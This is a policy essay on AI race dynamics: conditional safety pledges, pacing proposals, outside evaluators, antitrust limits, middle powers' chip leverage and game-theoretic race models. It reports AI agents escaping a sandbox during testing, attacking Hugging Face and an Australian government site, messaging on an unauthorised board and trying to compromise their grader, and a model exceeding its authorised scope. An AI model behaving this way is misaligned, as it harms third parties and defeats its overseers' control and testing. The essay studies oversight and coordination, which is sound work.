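A safety promise is easy to make years before it has to be kept. Suppose a company says that it will not train models above some level of ability until it can control them reliably. At first the promise does not restrict its work, and it pleases regulators and recruits. Once such a model is within reach, each month of waiting costs the company revenue and gives customers time to switch to a competitor. The managers may still think they should wait, but they see a rival who might not. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that each company may believe it is more careful than the others, and so conclude that it should keep going. The company then rewrites its promise to apply only when its competitors are equally careful.

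In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. The promise had appeared in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Other companies had already said that their safety measures could depend on what competitors did. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that year that its adoption of the measures might depend on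 whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

A conditional promise is reasonable in a trust dilemma. But these clauses let each company judge for itself what its rivals are doing, usually without access to their unreleased models. If one company relaxes its rules, the others have grounds to do the same, so the least careful developer can set the standard for all of them.

Appeals to conscience have done little to stop this competition. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead argues this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

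### Is a cautious leader better than a dropout?

The companies reply that a careful developer does more good at the frontier than it would by leaving. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that stopping alone would change who was in front but would not give society a better way to decide what to build. The least cautious developers might also catch up. A careful company that stays in the race can publish its safety practices, hire good researchers and speak to governments with authority.

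Amodei calls the intended effect a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. He says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few recruits have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that this works but thinks the standard Anthropic sets is still far too low. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place, whereas racing to build superintelligence encourages its rivals to race too.

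Some evidence supports Amodei's argument. When Anthropic offered in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI promised the same within hours. The argument's weakness is that any developer that thinks it is more careful than its competitors can use it, whatever it is building. A company making the argument would need to say clearly when it would stop. Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how he would know.

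### The accidents of 2026

The danger became harder to dismiss in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Roughly 95% were running an unreleased research model and the rest GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the program grading them.

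Holland & Knight call this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured test. The agents went well beyond their task and outside OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI was able to contain them, so it was not loss of control in the strictest sense.

Anthropic also disclosed that month that its internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. He blamed a culture that put growth and speed before safety. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

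Both companies paused training on their new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. OpenAI paused a second time in late September, after its agents had again escaped from a sandbox. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI made these sacrifices without an agreement with its rivals. But they were temporary, OpenAI alone decided when each would end, and outsiders largely had to take its word that it had stopped. A company that shelves a release can also keep using the model internally, and the July accident began during internal use.

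In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026), Siegler compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the comparison was flawed because AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

### From a letter to an accord

On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately developing AI more slowly than is possible, so that safety work can keep up. By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The total later passed 1,300, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared what was coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's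 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

The letter's signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not promise to slow down themselves. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. IFP, an American policy institute, found good evidence that AI was taking over more AI research, but was much less certain how far this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP also found "pacing" too vague to guide policy. It proposed setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and giving companies that crossed them incentives to move chips and staff into safety work or useful applications.

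Amodei went further on 12 September in his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In June he had complained of slow politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Now he proposed three steps, which Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* sets out:

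- outside evaluators would get the same access to a company's systems as employees, so that they could examine training, check safety practices and report incidents;
- frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government help where needed;
- governments would seek wider coordination that included authoritarian states, which he expected to be much harder.

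Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Musk replied "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed a version of the plan within hours. Hassabis had earlier proposed an industry body to test frontier models.

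Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. He argued that companies already had a strong incentive to fix badly behaved models, because consumers would not buy a dangerous product. That is true of faults that customers can see, but less true when an unreleased model attacks a third party, as happened in July, because the victims were not choosing whether to buy it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI committed to some of this in writing when they signed the White House accord with Trump on 29 September. The accord, whose title uses "Super Intelligence" in the administration's broad sense, covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board. It does not limit the speed of development, and no court can enforce it. The auditors can check whether a company follows its own controls, but a company that breaks its commitments faces only embarrassment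 or the president's displeasure.

### What the outside evaluators may see

Outside evaluators matter because some of the worst accidents may happen before the public hears of a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees. Fudenberg and Koh show in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) that secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger hidden lead before its rival reacts.

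OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and may set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

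Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. It will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential information, but OpenAI may not cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

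This is less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could discourage employees who know about a problem from speaking up. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It presented the programme as part of its commitments under the accord and, Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

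Mowshowitz says that Anthropic has not given outsiders full employee-like access either, and that both companies limit access partly to protect trade secrets. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. With that much money at stake, Accenture may hesitate to offend Anthropic. Even so, outsiders should learn more from these arrangements than from tests of finished models. Apollo's reports will show how much OpenAI lets it publish.

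### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

AI companies that agree to slow down together may break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harms. But a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering the justification. A joint pause is an agreement among rivals to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might put it in that category.

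Felstead examines a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies other developers, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger has been dealt with. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little assurance that others will pause. A formal agreement carries the greatest legal risk. An intermediate version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still halts another's work. Commitments, notification, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

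Safety may not be a sufficient legal defense for companies that agree to limit competition. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward agreements meant to prevent catastrophic risks to the public. But a company's lawyers must also consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

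Others think the antitrust danger is overstated. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the law protects restrictions that serve a legitimate joint purpose. His successors in government have also been fairly relaxed about joint safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who heads the division, offering to meet any laboratory with a concern. A 2014 federal policy statement already reassures companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. It would probably cover a warning about escaping AI agents, but it does not settle whether rivals may agree on when to train or release a model.

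There is also no up-to-date general guidance on collaboration between competitors. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024. The Trump administration began an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 and took comments until May, and the Justice Department has since considered an update.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, as TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) reports. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026). On 12 November four nonprofit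 groups sued the same four companies and Meta in a state court to stop them from developing or releasing new models.

### Whom a slowdown would protect

Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, though Amodei has described his request as a narrow waiver. The term "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects that established companies want rules and an exemption to keep others out. David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel. On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

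The suspicion has some basis. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Leaders benefit when everyone slows down equally, and large companies can afford auditors more easily than new ones. Companies can also use safety standards to avoid doing better. After carmakers worked together on cleaner emissions, the European Commission fined them about $1 billion for agreeing not to go beyond what the law required.

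Anthropic has a conflict of interest, but the danger could still be real, and some rules might not favour the company. A threshold that applied only to the most capable systems would mostly burden the companies already at the frontier. In his December essay, Amodei also takes positions that a cartel would be unlikely to want. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and says that companies that obey new AI rules should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He concedes that nobody should rely on large technology companies' self-regulation alone.

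Legislation would largely remove the competition-law problem, since companies that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring. It would also bind a company like Meta that declined to join a voluntary slowdown. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. But an American law would not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek, and American companies that dislike it could again argue that it would help China.

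## Countries that supply the chips, the money or the rules

Neither American nor Chinese law binds the other country's AI developers, but developers in both countries rely on products from elsewhere. Writers on AI call countries such as Japan, the Netherlands and India middle powers because they cannot match either leader but have a product, a market or enough diplomatic weight to influence both. These countries have little compute of their own. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

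Many of these governments fear depending on AI that someone else can switch off. Washington briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's top models in June 2026. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) notes that the suspension came less than two weeks after Anthropic had announced wider access to its Mythos model for governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. The governments of those countries had no say in the suspension.

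### From Dutch machines to Korean memory

A few countries could do something similar to the United States. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* draws on the idea of weaponised interdependence, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced in 2019. They argued that globalisation had created a few hubs that most cross-border business has to pass through. Whoever controls a hub can see what everyone else is doing and can cut them off. Farrell and Newman call this power to cut others off the chokepoint effect. Chip production has several such hubs.

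Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on silicon. The Netherlands could stop ASML from shipping new machines, and could also stop it from sending parts and engineers for machines already in use, which would hurt customers sooner. But ASML cannot build the machines without mirrors from Germany and key light-source parts from California, and American chip rules can apply to its sales abroad. The Dutch also have to consider China, which accounted for more than a third of ASML's machine sales in 2024. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended their order that November.

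Japanese companies make roughly 90% of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on. Tokyo Electron has a similar share of the market for the machines that apply and develop it. Japan could withhold either one, and a chip factory cut off from photoresist would have to stop once its stock ran out. In July 2019, during a dispute about wartime forced labour, Japan restricted sales of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea. The restrictions pushed Korean companies to find other suppliers and begin making more at home. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

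TSMC, a Taiwanese company, earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025 and makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, including Nvidia's. If Taiwan withheld them, the supply of new AI chips would largely stop. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and support against China, which claims the island, so it could hardly use this power against the United States. Taiwan's leverage may also shrink as TSMC expands its factories in Arizona.

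AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough for the processors to work without long waits. SK Hynix of South Korea supplied about 60% of it in mid-2025. Samsung, also South Korean, and the American company Micron supplied nearly all the rest. South Korea could therefore delay production of most new AI processors, though Micron would gain customers if it did. American troops help defend South Korea, and both Korean companies have large factories in China, so the South Korean government has reason to avoid offending either the United States or China.

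Suppliers can use these measures to slow the growth of compute, but not to switch off existing data centres, so a developer that already had enough chips could carry on. A halt in memory deliveries would stop the production of new processors within months, whereas a ban on new lithography machines could take years to have much effect.

### Money and sites in the Gulf

The Gulf states have money, cheap energy and land for data centres. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in Anthropic. A large data centre for Stargate, OpenAI's building programme, is under construction in Abu Dhabi (photograph in Chatham House, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, 2026).

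The Gulf governments hope AI will support their economies when oil no longer does. They could withhold investment or favour Chinese technology, but American developers can raise money elsewhere, and the Gulf's largest projects use American chips that need Washington's approval. Trump's new penalties for building data centres abroad could hit these projects directly. So far the Gulf states have used their money to join the race and have shown little interest in slowing it.

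### European rules and British tests

The European Union can set conditions for selling AI to about 450 million people. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

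The law works best on products that companies want to sell in Europe. It generally exempts military uses, and research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a laboratory could largely avoid the law by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use. The Commission also has to consider how Washington might retaliate if it took a leading American model off the European market.

*Capability club*, from the European foreign-policy institute ECFR, describes two ways for Europe and similar economies to secure access to frontier AI. They can depend on one of the leaders, which could then use that dependence to coerce them, or build their own models, which would probably cost too much for any one of them. ECFR points out that the United States has used its dominance in technology to press even Britain, a close ally, for concessions on trade and regulation.

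Britain's main asset is expertise. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before their release. It gives ministers technical advice that few other governments can get from their own staff, but it depends on companies for access to models and cannot block a release. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, argued at the United Nations in September that governments could not rely on technology companies to keep people safe. Britain will make AI central to its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

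### Countries that mainly want access

For India and most developing countries, being left out is a more immediate concern than superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* quotes Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warning of a "Second Great Divergence" like the one the Industrial Revolution opened between rich and poor countries. India has engineers and a very large market, but it needs foreign chips and models. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) observes that Brazil, Mexico, India and South Africa are trying their own AI strategies without expecting to win the race.

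Cameroon's telecommunications minister, Minette Libom Li Likeng, said in July that African countries must not become passive recipients of standards written without them. She also asked for partnerships in research, finance and infrastructure, according to Africtelegraph's *Le Cameroun rejoint la WAICO, nouvelle organisation mondiale de l'IA* (2026). A government in this position may support safety rules, but it will be suspicious of any that let the leaders in AI keep the best systems for themselves.

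Staying out of the race also does not protect a country from accidents the race causes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government website read non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Australia had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents.

### The United Nations and the summits

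In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The dialogue is open to every member state and first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody is discussing a treaty. At the Geneva meeting the United States warned that extensive regulation could hinder innovation, while China promoted its cheap open-source models as a way to reduce inequality, according to Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026).

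The UN Security Council has much more legal power. It can impose sanctions that all member states must apply, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. On 23 September 2026, France convened a meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the council. Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models and international reporting of serious incidents. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, rejected the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, telling the council that the race was "not a law of nature", as Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports.

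Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that the council and similar bodies should help countries share good practices, not set up "a global regulatory scheme". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported better regulation, emergency responses and cross-border cooperation. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* notes that the council had also discussed AI in 2023 and 2024. It did so again in September 2025, when Kratsios took much the same position. As long as Washington holds this view, its veto rules out any binding council resolution on AI.

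The AI summits are more informal. Governments have met at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi, and the next summit is in Geneva in June 2027. Governments can issue declarations and make voluntary promises there, but neither is binding, and a country that dislikes a declaration can decline to sign it, as the United States did in Paris. The host largely sets the agenda. The New Delhi summit, the first in a developing country, focused on sharing the benefits of AI.

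### China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan and most members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed. By November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

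Magliveras explains that any state may apply to join WAICO, that it deals only with civilian AI, and that its agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. A council of all members decides by consensus. If that fails, it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, if at least two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 countries joined and the minimum of 26 attended and voted, 18 votes would be enough. The Russian site Klerk.ru, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), gives 26 November as the day the agreement took effect, but that may be only the date of Russia's decree accepting it.

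WAICO is meant to coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards, share technology and help members develop their own AI. Magliveras thinks it could eventually adopt binding principles. Members mostly hope for practical help. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, called for affordable access to computing power and models for every country. But joining doesn't guarantee a country any chips, money or technology, and China is short of advanced chips itself.

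The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the launch. He called WAICO a natural development of an earlier Chinese initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua. As it stands, the organisation cannot restrain the race, because the United States is not a member, military AI is outside its scope, and its members mostly joined to get more AI. It may still matter for technical standards, since developing countries that adopt Chinese standards will find it easier to buy Chinese systems.

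Beijing has also invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to a Brussels report relayed by Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. The EU already belongs to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains. Magliveras doubts that WAICO will ever interest the EU, because the EU has binding rules of its own.

### Could a coalition restrain both leaders?

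PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's argument that the middle powers should act together. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible partners. These countries would let companies sell AI in their combined markets only if they accepted independent audits and tested their models before release. The countries would also jointly fund safety research, share testing facilities, monitor incidents together and try to agree on red lines for frontier AI at the Geneva summit. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for more coordination and an international AI agency.

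Other proposals aim mainly for better AI. ECFR wants the EU to start a club that would share the cost of developing frontier models with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The Hindustan Times article suggests a partnership of India, France and Japan, and cites Airbus, which European countries created by merging their aircraft makers to compete with American ones. A successful club would be less dependent on others, but it would also be another competitor. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, warns that coordination gets harder as development spreads to more countries, because more governments have to agree. A club founded to build frontier AI could therefore make a later slowdown harder.

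The market conditions that LaForge and Orr propose could sway a company that expected to lose more by being shut out of the market than by complying. The Commission already has the legal power to enforce such conditions in Europe. Other members could agree to bar any model the Commission had withdrawn, or to accept the results of a shared testing institute. They could also require a company to let auditors observe its training before it could sell anything. This would help with dangerous models the company never released.

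These conditions would put less pressure on Chinese developers, because anyone can download their open models and many users pay them nothing. The coalition could stop its members' governments and large companies from using an unapproved model, but would struggle to stop everyone else.

Withholding chips or machines would put more pressure on the leaders, but it could easily be lopsided. Suppose that the United States and China are in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and that the coalition cuts off supplies only to the United States whenever it races, at a cost to it of 2 points. The payoffs, with America's first, become:

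| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **America races** | 2, 1 | 0, 2 |

Whatever China does, America now does better to hold back. It gets 3 points instead of 2 if China also holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China still does better to race. The only stable outcome is that America holds back while China races, which is what American officials say they fear. If China also lost 2 points by racing, each country would do better to hold back whatever the other did, and each would get 3.

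A real embargo would probably fall between these two cases. The coalition could hurt China, whose factories still buy older ASML machines and Japanese chemicals. But China already cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines and is working hard to replace its foreign suppliers. American developers, meanwhile, get nearly all their best processors from TSMC. The coalition would have to punish both countries about equally and persuade Washington that it was doing so.

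Many of its members would be reluctant to try. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe rely on American forces for their defence, and Taiwan relies on American weapons. Washington could threaten to withdraw that support, impose tariffs or cut off access to the best American models again. Each member would also be tempted to let the others take the risk. Gideon Rachman's column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) is more hopeful. It accepts that no middle power can match the leaders alone, but argues that together they can keep some choice over their technology.

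These countries keep more choice if the alternatives are good, because a threat to change suppliers is believable when a cheap or open model can do the same job. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. Winter-Levy and colleagues also consider a future of fast progress in which a few companies pull far ahead and prevent others from copying them. In that future, a threat to switch would be weak, and a place in the supply chain would be worth most.

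Even then, they expect countries to use that place mainly to keep Washington from cutting them off. A government that trades memory chips or lithography machines for access to frontier models contributes to the race. It may also act too late. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers underestimate how fast AI is advancing and are weakening their positions as a result.

A coalition therefore has a better chance of imposing safety conditions on companies than of forcing either leader to stop. If the leaders wanted to stop, the suppliers could be very useful to them. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would start with only the United States and China on its executive council, but suggests that states with particular leverage over AI might join them. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would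 have a strong claim to seats, because their companies' records of who bought the machines, processors and memory would help each side check how much compute the other could have.

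## Why competitors cut safety: models of a race

Since 2013, economists and political scientists have built mathematical models to explain why a developer that fears an accident would still race. In these models, competition gives developers a reason to go faster or take fewer precautions than they would if they could all agree. The models differ on what makes the problem worse, and especially on whether it is better for competitors to know how far ahead or behind they are.

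### The 2013 model

The best-known model appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

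The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters compared with dropping precautions. A team can gain at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions, which will rarely change who wins if *μ* is 10. But if *μ* is one half, a team without precautions always beats a fully careful one.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* (enmity) measures how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

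Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since the teams are in identical positions, they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find the Nash equilibrium, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

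- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Each extra win replaces a rival's victory, worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the team, with its own, worth *s*. The difference is *es*, so the team gains *εes*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now more dangerous by *ε*. The team loses *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *es*/*μ* = 1/*n*. Rearranging gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

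or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams reduce safety because a team's precautions only matter if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often. Enmity reduces safety because it makes each extra win more valuable. A higher *μ* increases safety because cutting corners wins fewer races.

With *μ* = 2, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
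|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

For two teams with *e* = 1 and no information, *s* is 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk. For five teams, *s* is 2/(1 × 5) = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

All five teams would be better off if all were careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff, which for *e* = 1 is the average safety level divided by the number of teams. In equilibrium that is 0.4/5, or 0.08. If all five chose complete safety, each would win one time in five and could expect 0.20. But any one of them could then do better by cutting its precautions slightly, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

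### Why more information can raise the risk

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', in equilibrium it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take fewer precautions than strong ones. A weak team will probably lose whatever it does, so cutting safety might win it the race and seldom endangers a victory it would have had anyway.

For two teams with *e* = 1, the formula becomes *s* = *c*/2. With *μ* = 2, both teams chose a safety level of 1 when nobody knew anything. Now only a team with the highest possible capability does, and an average team chooses one half. The more capable team still always wins, because *c* − *c*/2 grows with *c*. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is one third.

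If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice depends on its lead over the runner-up, *Δ* (delta). The runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety a little below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so it has no reason to overtake if *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if that is lower. A lower level would add danger without making the leader more likely to win.

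When *e* is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, a leader with capability 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the risk is 25%. If capabilities are public and the runner-up has 1.2, the leader sees that it is only 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.3, which raises the risk to 70%. If the runner-up has only 0.4, the leader sees that it is 1.1 ahead and chooses complete safety. Publishing capabilities therefore makes a close race more dangerous and an uneven one safer. For two such teams with *μ* = 2, the added danger outweighs the added safety on average, so the risk rises from 33% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from spreading true information.

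The difference grows as skill becomes more important. When teams know only their own capability, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When all capabilities are public, the winner can be dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability. At *μ* = 4, with two teams and *e* = 1, the formulas give a risk of 0.08 with private information and 0.23 with public information. Private information can be more dangerous than public information when skill and enmity both matter little. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 0.78 with private information and 0.67 with public information. The risk when teams know no capabilities, not even their own, is never higher than in either of these cases.

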